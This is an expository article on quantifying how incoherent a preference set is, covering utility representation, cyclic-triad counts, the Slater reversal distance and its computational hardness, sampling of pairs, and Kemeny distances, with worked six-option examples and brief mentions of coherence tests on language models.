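# Measuring how incoherent a set of preferences is, and how far it is from being representable

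## Preference sets and what it means to represent them

A preference is a comparison in which an agent, such as a shopper, a firm, a committee or a language model, would rather have one thing than another. A preference set is a finite list of options together with the agent's comparisons between pairs of them. The set is representable when some assignment of numbers to the options, called a utility function, reproduces every comparison exactly. Decision theorists call preferences coherent when they fit together, and representability is their usual standard for this, though some theories also ask for probabilities, which makes the standard stricter.

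Representability in this sense is all or nothing, and few people's choices meet it. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. The same customers also made 22 investment choices in an experiment. Only 15.5% of them made supermarket purchases that a utility function could fully explain, and only 28.2% made investment choices that one could. Most of the departures were small, however. The researchers used a common efficiency index, which equals 1 for perfectly consistent choices and falls as the share of the budget that must be disregarded to remove the contradictions rises. The average was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. A yes-or-no test would put the typical customer in the same class as someone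 who invests at random, even though only 1.5% of the scores exceeded 0.9 when the researchers simulated random investing.

Language models also fail the exact test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports tests of five models on 12 sets of moral vignettes that varied in severity and order of presentation. No model's choices met a standard of transitivity on all 12 sets, but in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and vignette set, the choices fit a single ranking of moral principles. People have on occasion violated nearly every proposed axiom of logic, probability and decision theory, whereas finding incoherence in a rat is noteworthy, according to *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science.

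A pass-or-fail test that nearly everyone fails cannot show improvement, because an agent that gets rid of 99 contradictions out of 100 still fails. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the probability that three options drawn at random form a cycle. It finds that across 20 models this probability falls as general capability rises, a trend that pass-or-fail results would mostly hide. Economists have made the same complaint about exact tests for decades. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) called such tests "sharp", because the data either satisfy them exactly or fail. He argued that exact optimization is not a very interesting hypothesis, because nobody expects it of real consumers and nearly optimizing behaviour is just as good for most purposes.

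### Preference, indifference and missing comparisons

The basic relation is weak preference. Write x ≽ y when the agent regards x as at least as good as y. Everything else follows from it, as in the lecture notes of Oyama (2025), in *Preference and Choice*:

- The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- The agent is indifferent between x and y, written x ~ y, when both hold.
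- The comparison is missing when neither holds.

A relation with no missing comparisons is complete.

An agent names no winner both when it is indifferent between two options and when the comparison is missing, but the two cases have different consequences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between x and y and strictly prefers y to z. If its preferences are transitive (defined below), it must also strictly prefer x to z. If the comparison of x with y is missing instead, nothing follows about x and z. A researcher who records every "can't say" as a tie therefore adds commitments the agent never made, and some of these may create contradictions.

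A preference set can lack a comparison for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts these gaps by how the agent could fill them. Some have a single answer, which the agent would reach with more information or more thought. Others could be resolved in more than one way. Still others can never be filled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than losing the giant panda. Data sets can also lack comparisons because nobody asked for them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared 200 questions by giving each model 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs.

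A relation is transitive when, for any options x, y, and z, x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A cycle is a chain of weak preferences that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference. The simplest cycle made up only of strict preferences is the cyclic triad, in which the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

Sensible people can have cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Triads can also arise from sensible preferences. A buyer might compare three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 a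 nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each pair, she finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. She prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and can give a good reason for each choice.

When a preference set is complete and has no ties, checking for triads is enough to find out whether it has a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a triad. Suppose a shortest cycle had more than three options and started x ≻ y ≻ z. Either z ≻ x or x ≻ z, since the set is complete and has no ties. If z ≻ x, then x, y and z form a triad, which is a shorter cycle. If x ≻ z, skipping y gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the cycle was a shortest one.

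### When a utility function exists

A utility function for a preference relation gives each option x a number u(x) so that x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For a complete relation on finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the relation is transitive.

Half of this is immediate, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay on expected utility, gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Scores for the toppings would have to satisfy u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

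To prove the other half, we construct a utility function by counting. Following Oyama, let L(x) be the set of options y with x ≽ y, including x itself, and let u(x) be the number of options in L(x). We then check two cases to show that u represents ≽.

1. Suppose x ≽ y. Anything that y is at least as good as, x is at least as good as too, by transitivity. So L(x) contains all of L(y), and u(x) ≥ u(y).
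2. Suppose x ≽ y fails. Completeness then gives y ≻ x, and by the same reasoning L(y) contains all of L(x). But L(y) also contains y, which L(x) does not. So u(y) > u(x).

The numbers therefore match the preferences in every case. If an agent ranks six options from a down to f, without ties, the scores 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the agent's preferences. Only the order of the scores matters. The scores 1,000, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences equally well, so the scores don't show how much the agent prefers a to b.

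Completeness and transitivity guarantee a representing function when there are finitely many options, but may not when there are infinitely many. The standard counterexample ranks the points of a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that finite sets can fail as well, which is a slip, since the counting argument covers all of them.) No function can match an incomplete relation exactly, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. But if a finite list has no cycle, some function gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, and gives equal numbers to options the agent ranks equally. Its numbers mean nothing for pairs the agent has not compared.

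Transitivity is a demanding condition, and it quickly becomes more so as the number of options grows. Six options make 15 pairs. Leaving ties aside, an agent can settle those pairs in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, and only 720 of these, about 2%, are transitive rankings. With ten options, the share is roughly one in ten million. Adding a comparison can turn a pass into a fail by closing a cycle, but it can't turn a fail into a pass, because the old cycle remains. Pass/fail results from questionnaires of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

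### What a measure of incoherence can measure

At a minimum, a measure should be zero for representable sets and positive for all others. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, call this property accuracy. They proved that for purchase data no accurate index can also be continuous, because a series of consistent purchase records can converge on an inconsistent one, where an accurate index has to jump from zero. This problem doesn't arise for finite lists of comparisons, since two such lists are either identical or differ by at least one whole comparison. There is much less agreement about what else a measure should satisfy, in good part because people have been asking three different questions.

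One way to measure incoherence is by how much must change before the preferences become consistent. The researcher looks for the smallest repair, which might mean reversing the fewest comparisons, discarding the fewest observations, or moving the data the shortest distance to a consistent set. This measure does not depend on whether the inconsistency would ever harm the agent.

Another measure is how much the agent can lose. The diner with the circular taste in pizza is about to get a mushroom slice, pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onions and another back to mushrooms. The diner ends up with the original slice and one penny less. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector pays ten cents for every swap, so two rounds of trades cost 60 cents, and there is no natural stopping point. The total loss therefore depends on how long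 the dealer keeps going and how large the stakes are, and neither has much to do with how incoherent the collector is. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) addresses this problem for bookmakers whose prices match no set of probabilities by dividing the sure loss by a measure of the size of the bets, which turns the loss into a rate.

The remaining question is how badly the best-fitting representation fits. To answer it, the researcher adds up a penalty for everything a utility function gets wrong and searches for the function with the lowest total. In the notation of Chen, Lanier and Quah, a loss function Q(U; D) gives the penalty for describing the data D by the utility function U, and the index for D is the lowest value (strictly, the greatest lower bound) of Q over all permitted functions U.

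The answer to the question about fit depends almost entirely on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is one point for every pair that the function ranks the wrong way round, the lowest penalty is the fewest reversals, and the question about fit has the same answer as one version of the question about repair. If the penalty is measured in money, the answer is closer to that of the question about loss. Varian gave the example of a consumer who buys quantities of goods far from those the fitted utility function predicts, but who wastes very little money according to that function.

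For the supermarket customers, it matters somewhat in practice which question one asks. Chen, Liu and colleagues calculated four indices for each person and found an average rank correlation of about 0.81 between them, so people who did well on one tended to do well on the others. But the correlation was only 0.58 between the share of purchases that one can keep without contradiction and the money a trader could extract, so many people could rank differently on these two measures.

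The same study also found that a customer's score in the investment experiment had almost no correlation with that customer's score in the supermarket, whichever index the researchers used. So a score describes a preference set, and treating it as a trait of the agent requires further evidence. The same caution applies to a language model that researchers have tested on only one kind of question.

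### Two preference sets over six options

Two small examples show the differences. In both, the agent compares all 15 pairs of the options a, b, c, d, e and f, and is never indifferent.

In set X the agent ranks the options in alphabetical order, with a at the top, except that the agent prefers f to a.

In set Y the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. It also prefers d to e, e to f, and f to d, and it prefers each of a, b, and c to each of d, e, and f.

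| Option | In set X, the agent prefers it to | In set Y, the agent prefers it to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | b, d, e, f |
| b | c, d, e, f | c, d, e, f |
| c | d, e, f | a, d, e, f |
| d | e, f | e |
| e | f | f |
| f | a | d |

Neither set has a utility function, because both contain cycles. Set X contains a ≻ b ≻ f ≻ a, and set Y was constructed to contain cycles. The yes-or-no test therefore gives the same result for both, although their inconsistencies are in different places. Suppose that a, b and c are holidays and d, e and f are dental procedures. The agent with set Y has cyclic preferences among the holidays and among the procedures, but prefers every holiday to every procedure. The agent with set X ranks the holidays consistently, and the procedures too, but prefers the worst procedure to the best holiday.

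## The fewest reversals needed to reach a consistent ranking

Sets X and Y both contain cycles. We can measure how incoherent each set is by counting its cycles, or by counting the fewest comparisons the agent would have to reverse to remove them. These two counts rank X and Y in opposite orders.

### Counting cyclic triads

In 1940 the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting cyclic triads, for experiments in which a judge compares objects two at a time. To compare lists of different lengths, they divided the count by the largest number of cyclic triads the list could hold. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, restates their coefficient. For n options and d cyclic triads, it is

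- ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n) when n is odd,
- ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n) when n is even.

The coefficient of consistence equals 1 for a consistent ranking and 0 when there are as many cyclic triads as possible. The formulas assume that the judge never declares a tie. Without ties, four options can form at most two cyclic triads, but with ties, all four of their triads can be inconsistent.

Finding d takes no search, because it depends only on how many comparisons each option wins. A triad without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with w wins is that option in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the cyclic ones:

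d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2, where the sum runs over the options.

In set X the options win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. The sum is 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 16, and six options make 20 triads, so d = 4. In set Y they win 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons. The sum is 18, so d = 2.

The same formula gives the maximum d, because the sum is smallest when the wins are as equal as possible. If n is odd, every option can win (n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the maximum is (n³ − n)/24. If n is even, half the options must win one more comparison than the other half, which lowers the maximum to (n³ − 4n)/24, or 8 for six options. The coefficient is therefore 0.5 for X and 0.75 for Y, so Y looks more coherent.

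But all four of X's cyclic triads contain the same preference, f over a. If the agent had answered that one question the other way, its preferences would have been consistent. Reversing one pair in an otherwise consistent ranking creates one cyclic triad for each option ranked between the two, and four options rank between a and f. In a list of 100 options, reversing the top and bottom creates 98 cyclic triads. Reversing two neighbours creates none, since the result is just a different ranking.

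### Counting reversals

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified the triad as a unit only by its simplicity and convenience. He proposed counting the fewest preferences one must reverse to get a consistent ranking. This count is the reversal distance, which mathematicians also call the Slater index, as in *Indecomposable tournaments with minimum Slater index* (Belkhechine, Ben Salha and Romdhane, 2026).

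Set X has a reversal distance of 1, and Set Y has a distance of 2. No single reversal can break both of Set Y's cyclic triads because they have no pair in common, but reversing both c ≻ a and f ≻ d produces the alphabetical ranking.

| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads (maximum 8) | 4 | 2 |
| Kendall–Babington Smith coefficient | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reversal distance | 1 | 2 |
| Reversals as a share of the 15 pairs | 7% | 13% |

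The distance is always a definite number, but more than one ranking may lie at that distance. Mass and colleagues (1995) call each of these rankings a "nearest adjoining order". Set X has only one, because f ≻ a is the only preference common to all its cyclic triads. A single cyclic triad has three, since reversing any one of its preferences breaks the cycle, so set Y has 3 × 3 = 9. Any of a, b and c can come first in a nearest ranking of Y. The data show only that at least one comparison in each triad has to change, so it would be wrong to pick one of the nine rankings and call the comparisons that disagree with it the agent's mistakes.

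Slater's problem is also a standard one in graph theory. Draw a point for each option and an arrow from the preferred option to the other one in every pair. Graph theorists call the result a tournament, because it could equally record a competition in which everyone plays everyone once. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The smallest feedback arc set has the same size as the reversal distance, for two reasons:

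1. Suppose that reversing certain arrows produces a consistent ranking. All the other arrows already agree with that ranking, so they contain no cycle. The reversed arrows therefore form a feedback arc set.
2. Suppose that removing certain arrows leaves no cycle. Some ranking then agrees with every arrow that remains. Any arrow that disagrees with this ranking must be among those removed, so reversing only the disagreeing ones is enough, and there are no more of them than the number removed.

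The second step reverses only the arrows that disagree with the ranking, because reversing others too can leave a cycle. For example, removing all three arrows of a cyclic triad destroys the cycle, but reversing all three produces a cycle in the opposite direction.

### How each count limits the other

Take a nearest ranking and the i preferences that disagree with it. Every cyclic triad contains at least one of these, since three preferences that all agreed with a ranking could not form a cycle. Each pair of options belongs to n − 2 triads, one for each possible third option. The i preferences therefore account for at most i(n − 2) cyclic triads, and

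d ≤ i(n − 2).

Set X reaches this limit, with 4 cyclic triads from one reversal. Rearranging the inequality gives a quick lower bound of d/(n − 2) on the distance i.

Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, proved that n options with at most t cyclic triads never need more than 27√(nt) reversals. They start by finding an option v that wins at least n/6 comparisons, loses at least n/6, and belongs to at most 18t/n cyclic triads. They place the options that beat v above it and the options that v beats below it. If an option y below v beats an option x above v, the three form a cyclic triad, because x beats v and v beats y. There are therefore at most 18t/n such preferences. Fox and Sudakov reverse these and repeat the procedure separately on the options above and below v. Once a group has 36√(t/n) options or fewer, they stop splitting it and reverse at most half of the pairs inside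 it. The splits require at most 18√(nt) reversals in total, and the final groups at most 9√(nt).

It follows that on long lists neither measure can approach zero unless the other does too. If a consistent ranking requires reversing some fixed share of the pairs, then at least some fixed share of the triads is cyclic. But the share of triads that are cyclic can be much smaller than the share of pairs that need reversing. Fox and Sudakov give an example made of blocks, each ranked entirely above the next. A block has three groups of k options, with every option in the first group preferred to every option in the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The agent ranks the options inside each group consistently. Each block then has k³ cyclic triads and needs k² reversals. Set Y is the case of two blocks with k = 1. Ten blocks with k = 10 make a list of 300 options with 10,000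 cyclic triads. This list needs 1,000 reversals, but the lower bound d/(n − 2) gives only 34. With 22 blocks of large groups, a consistent ranking requires reversing about 1% of the pairs, but fewer than 0.05% of the triads are cyclic.

These examples always need √(nt/3) reversals, so the square root in the bound is right and the best constant lies between 0.58 and 27. A constant of 27 is too large to be much use on real data, because no set ever needs more than half of its pairs reversed, and the bound improves on that only when fewer than about 0.2% of the possible cyclic triads are present. Fox and Sudakov made no serious attempt to find good constants, and it is better to compute the reversal distance of a particular set directly.

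### The worst case

The limit of one half holds because every pair agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two must agree with at least half of the pairs. Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, improved this slightly. In any set, some option wins at least half of its comparisons. Putting that option first, removing it from the list and repeating the process produces a ranking that agrees with at least ⌊n/2⌋ × ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ pairs, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is always a little more than half.

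They also proved that one can't do much better in general. There are 2^N ways to settle N pairs, and only a tiny fraction of them agree with a given ranking on noticeably more than half of the pairs, just as few long series of coin tosses have noticeably more heads than tails. This fraction shrinks exponentially with N, which grows as n²/2. The number of rankings, n!, grows much more slowly than the fraction shrinks, so for long lists nearly all ways of settling the pairs disagree with every ranking on close to half of them. An agent that answers by tossing a coin will therefore usually score near the worst possible.

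In the worst case, the share of pairs that must be reversed approaches one half slowly as the number of options, n, grows. Erdős and Moon showed that the best ranking of a worst-case set agrees with at most about ½√(n³ log n) pairs beyond half. Joel Spencer and Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega later sharpened this result, as Satake (2019) recounts in *A constructive solution to a problem of ranking tournaments*. They showed that the excess grows as n^1.5, so as a share of all pairs it falls only as 1/√n. For short lists, the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the exact maximum in its entry *Minimal number of arcs whose reversal yields a transitive tournament*. The maximum is 4 reversals for six options (27% of pairs), 15 for ten (33%) and 28 for thirteen (36%).

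The share of reversals is hard to interpret without this ceiling. Making Set Y consistent requires reversing 13% of its pairs, which is half the maximum for six options. With many thousands of options, 13% would be little more than a quarter of the maximum.

The counting argument proves that very inconsistent sets exist but doesn't produce one. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* uses an explicit family. In the seven-option case, the options are numbered 0 to 6, and option i beats option j whenever i − j leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7. Options 0, 1 and 3 form a cyclic triad. Repeatedly adding 1 to each number, with 6 going back to 0, gives seven cyclic triads that together use each of the 21 pairs exactly once. Because no two triads share a pair, each needs its own reversal, so the distance is at least 7, which is also the maximum for seven options. The remainders 1, 2 and 4 are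 the nonzero remainders that squares leave on division by 7, and the same construction works for any prime that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. As the prime grows, the share of pairs that must be reversed approaches one half.

This family also exposes a weakness in the Kendall–Babington Smith coefficient, which is 0 both for this family and for options arranged in a circle, where each option beats the half of the others that come next clockwise. The coefficient depends only on the numbers of wins, and in both cases all options have the same number of wins, which makes the number of cyclic triads as large as possible. But with many options, cutting the circle at any point and reading clockwise gives a ranking that disagrees with only about a quarter of the pairs, while this family is nearly twice as far from a consistent ranking.

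### Computing the distance

A computer can try all 720 rankings of six options, but 20 options have about 2.4 quintillion. Building the ranking from the top down avoids most of this work. For any group of options placed at the top, the order that needs the fewest reversals does not depend on how the rest are ordered, so the computer only has to store one result for each possible group. There are about a million groups for 20 options, and each further option doubles that number, which makes the method impractical well before 100 options.

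Longer lists call for an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each pair, let x(a,b) be 1 if the ranking places a above b and 0 if it places b above a, so that x(b,a) = 1 − x(a,b). The program minimizes the number of the agent's preferences a ≻ b for which x(a,b) = 0. Every triad must also satisfy

1 ≤ x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) ≤ 2.

A sum of 3 would mean a cycle in one direction, and a sum of 0 a cycle in the other. No other constraint is needed, because a complete set of preferences without ties or cyclic triads is a ranking. Six options give 15 variables and 20 constraints, while 200 options give 19,900 variables and 1,313,400 constraints. However, a solver can start with a few constraints and add others only when its current answer violates them.

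No known method is fast for every set. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. Alon proved the conjecture, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, proved it independently with a simpler construction. Both proofs start from networks in which many pairs have no arrow, a case already known to be NP-hard. They replace each point with a large group of points, and each arrow with arrows from every member of one group to every member of the other. They then fill the gaps with arrows that add nearly the same number of disagreements whatever the ranking, so the answer for the original network can be worked out from the answer for the full tournament.

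Even checking a proposed solution is hard. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, a 2026 paper, shows that it is coNP-hard to check whether a given ranking is a nearest one, and also coNP-hard to check whether it is the only nearest one. Anyone who has a closer ranking can quickly show that the given one is not nearest, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no closer ranking exists.

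Approximate answers are much easier to get. The simplest method is to rank the options by their number of wins. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that this ranking disagrees with at most five times as many pairs as the best ranking does. The proof compares each option's position, counted from 0 at the top, with its number of losses. In any ranking, the differences between these two numbers, summed over all options, are at most twice the number of disagreements. Ranking by wins makes this sum as small as possible, so for both the ranking by wins and the best ranking, the sum is at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. By the triangle inequality, the options' positions in these two rankings differ by a total of at most four times that minimum. Moving options by a given total distance adds at most that many disagreements,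 so the ranking by wins has at most 1 + 4 = 5 times the minimum.

The factor of five can't be improved, since Coppersmith and colleagues built tournaments that come arbitrarily close to it even when ties are broken in the best possible way. Tie-breaking can matter a good deal on small sets. In set X, a and b tie with four wins each, and e and f tie with one each. Placing a before b and e before f gives the nearest ranking, with one disagreement, while reversing both pairs gives three.

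Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006), in *How to rank with few errors*, went further with a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum. It starts with a rough ranking and moves single options to better positions until no such move helps, a procedure that Slater and his colleague Alway had already used in 1961. It then splits the list into smaller and smaller parts. For each part, it compares the result of further splitting with a ranking from a sampling method, whose error is small relative to the total number of pairs, and keeps the better one. The sampling error is comparatively small when a part has many unavoidable disagreements. If there are few, the current ranking must already be close to the best one, so splitting it adds little error.

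For a fixed accuracy, the running time grows only as a power of n, but it grows doubly exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. For measuring coherence, the error as a share of all pairs matters more than the error as a percentage of the number of reversals, and it is easier to keep small. Alon notes that fast methods can find the number of reversals to within any fixed fraction of n², but finding it to within n^1.99 is NP-hard.

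The number of pairs on which any ranking disagrees with the preferences is an upper bound on the distance. Disjoint cycles give a lower bound, because a set with k cycles, no two of which share a pair, needs at least k reversals. Counting only triads may not give the best lower bound. Suppose five options are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two clockwise. At most two of the cyclic triads can be disjoint, but the four remaining pairs form a longer cycle, which raises the bound to 3. Ranking the options clockwise from any starting point gives exactly three disagreements, so the distance is 3.

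*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives fast methods for a class of tournaments in which the largest number of disjoint cycles always equals the minimum number of reversals, even when some pairs count more than others. In general, the number of disjoint cycles can be smaller. Each cycle uses at least three pairs, so this number can't exceed a third of the pairs, while the minimum number of reversals can approach half. Allowing fractions in the integer program doesn't remove this limit, because setting x(a,b) to 2/3 for every preference a ≻ b satisfies all the triad constraints and gives an objective value of a third of the number of pairs.

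### When some pairs are missing

Researchers often ask about only a small sample of the pairs, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave each model 900 of the 19,900 pairs among 200 questions. The fewest reversals within the sample is a lower bound for the full set, because the best ranking of the full set disagrees with at least as many sampled pairs as the best ranking of the sample does. The sample gives no useful upper bound without further assumptions, because the 19,000 missing comparisons could all contradict the ranking that best fits it.

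A small sample can also look coherent because it has few opportunities for cycles. If 199 comparisons link 200 options in a chain, they can't contain a cycle, whatever the answers. Erdős and Moon state that the worst case for incomplete sets also approaches one half if the number of comparisons grows faster than n log n. For 200 options, n log n is about 1,060, so their result doesn't justify using one half as the ceiling for a sample of 900. Checking only triads can also miss cycles. In a random sample of 900 pairs, only about 120 of the 1,313,400 triads would have all three comparisons, and a longer cycle may contain no complete triad.

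A random sample of pairs gives an accurate estimate of how often the agent disagrees with a ranking that the researcher chose in advance. But a ranking chosen because it fits the sample best will usually fit the other pairs less well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a guarantee that covers all n! rankings at once. With 95% probability, the share of disagreements in a random sample of m pairs differs from the share in the full set by at most √((ln n! + 3.7)/2m) for every ranking. With 200 options and 900 pairs, this limit is 69 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 170,000 pairs, and only 19,900 exist. The guarantee is conservative, and real errors may be much smaller, but it becomes informative only for far longer lists.

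Sampling whole triads avoids the problem because it doesn't require fitting a ranking. If 5% of all triads are cyclic, a random sample of 1,000 triads estimates that share with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, however long the list is. The sample takes up to 3,000 comparisons and gives little information about the reversal distance, because the general bounds between the two measures are so loose.

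Missing pairs also make the computation harder. The method of Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy requires a comparison for every pair. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) notes that, for networks with gaps, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the minimum in every case unless P = NP. An integer program can still handle many such samples, with a variable for every pair and a penalty only for reversing pairs that the agent compared.

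## Kemeny distances for ties, gaps and strengths of preference

The Slater index counts only reversals, but agents also declare ties, leave pairs uncompared, and sometimes state how much they prefer one option to another. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a distance between rankings that allows for ties. Others later extended it to uncompared pairs, but strengths of preference need a different method.

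### Counting ordered pairs

Treat a preference relation R as the set of ordered pairs (x, y) for which x ≽ y. The Kemeny distance between R and another relation R′ is the number of ordered pairs that belong to one but not the other:

δ(R, R′) = |R \ R′| + |R′ \ R|,

where R \ R′ means the pairs in R that are not in R′. If a ≻ b, the relation contains (a, b) but not (b, a). Reversing the preference removes one pair and adds the other, so it costs 2. A tie contains both pairs, so turning a ≻ b into a tie costs 1.

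If a set has no ties or gaps, its distance to the nearest ranking is twice the Slater index, so it is 2 for set X and 4 for set Y. Allowing ties in the ranking doesn't reduce this distance. Tying k options adds 1 to the distance for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among them. For any strict order of these options, either that order or its reverse disagrees with the set's preferences on at most half of those pairs. Each disagreement adds 2, so replacing the tie with whichever order disagrees less doesn't increase the distance.

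Kemeny derived the distance from five conditions, and he and Laurie Snell published the proof in 1962. As Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, restate them, the conditions are:

- The distance is never negative, is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the length of a route through a third ranking.
- If R′ lies between R and R″, the distance from R to R″ is the sum of the distances from R to R′ and from R′ to R″. "Between" means that R′ contains every ordered pair that R and R″ share, and no pair that both lack.
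- Relabelling the options does not change the distance.
- Deleting options from the top or bottom does not change the distance if both rankings order them identically.
- The smallest positive distance is 1.

Can and Storcken proved that the condition about deleting options follows from the other four, and that none of those four follows from the rest. Their proof starts with two rankings that differ only in three consecutive places, where one has x, y, z and the other has z, y, x. Swapping neighbours turns one into the other by two routes. One swaps the upper two places, then the lower two, then the upper two again, and the other swaps lower, upper, lower. Every ranking along the way lies between the two ends, so both routes must have the same total length. If an upper swap has length u and a lower swap has length l, then 2u + l = 2l + u, so u = l. Swapping neighbours therefore adds the same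 distance everywhere in the ranking. A tie between x and y lies between the two strict orders, and relabelling x and y turns the distance from the tie to one order into the distance to the other, so the tie is exactly halfway.

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, object to giving swaps the same weight everywhere in a ranking, because an economist usually cares about what an agent would choose. In a ranking of five options, swapping the top two changes the agent's choice from all eight menus that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes its choice only from the menu consisting of those two. The Kemeny distance is 2 in both cases. For every possible menu, Nishimura and Ok count the options that are best under one ranking but not the other. The total is 16 for the top swap and 2 for the bottom one.

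Any distance that gives more weight to the top has to violate one of Kemeny's conditions, and Nishimura and Ok's violates the one about betweenness. A more serious drawback for measuring incoherence is that they define it only for relations with no cycle of strict preferences. In a menu that consists of a cyclic triad, the agent prefers some other option in the menu to each one, so there is no best option to compare.

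### Distance to what?

Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, recount that Kemeny wanted a way to find a consensus among several people's rankings. His distance therefore compared complete rankings. Kenneth Bogart extended it in 1973 to partial orders, which are transitive but may have gaps, and in 1975 to asymmetric relations, which need not be transitive. Bogart's partial orders had no ties, but Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, derived a distance that allows both ties and gaps.

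These versions all add 2 to the distance for a reversal and 1 for replacing a strict preference with a gap. They differ on how far a tie is from a gap. If we count ordered pairs of weak preferences, a tie contains two pairs and a gap contains none, so the distance is 2. If we count only strict preferences, neither contains any, so the distance is 0. Cook and colleagues assume that a gap is as far from a tie as it is from a strict preference, which makes the distance 1. A researcher with many "can't say" answers should therefore report which version they used and how they coded those answers.

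Once the distance applies to relations that aren't rankings, it can measure an agent's incoherence as the smallest distance from the agent's relation to any member of a chosen class of coherent relations. Nishimura and Ok suggest using this to measure how far a relation violates an axiom of rationality. *Metric and latticial medians* (Monjardet, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2009) describes the general problem of finding the member of a chosen class with the smallest total distance to a group of relations. Measuring one agent's incoherence is the special case in which the group contains only that agent's relation.

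The distance depends on which class of relations it is measured to. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Dropping the comparison of c with a removes the cycle, so the distance to the nearest acyclic relation is 1. But the result isn't a ranking, because transitivity requires a ≻ c. To get a ranking, we have to reverse one of the preferences, so the distance to the nearest ranking is 2.

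For complete sets without ties, this choice only changes the scale. The distance to the nearest acyclic relation equals the size of the smallest feedback arc set, which is half the distance to the nearest ranking. With gaps, the choice matters more, because the distance to the nearest ranking also counts missing comparisons. A measure of contradiction alone therefore needs a target class that allows gaps. An agent that prefers a to b and b to c but has never compared a with c is at distance 0 from the acyclic relations and distance 1 from the rankings. An agent that has compared none of six options is at distance 15 from the nearest ranking, farther than set Y, even though it has never contradicted itself.

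The distance to a complete ranking can still be useful as a measure of indecision. But Nishimura and Ok (2023) argue in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* that the Kemeny distance is too coarse to identify the best way to fill the gaps. If the agent's preferences are transitive, filling a gap with a strict preference adds 1 to the distance whichever option is preferred, so every strict ranking that respects the existing preferences is equally close. For the agent that has compared nothing, all 720 strict rankings of the six options are equally close.

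### Kemeny's voting rule

The Kemeny voting rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. That total measures disagreement between voters, and it can be large even when each voter's preferences are perfectly coherent.

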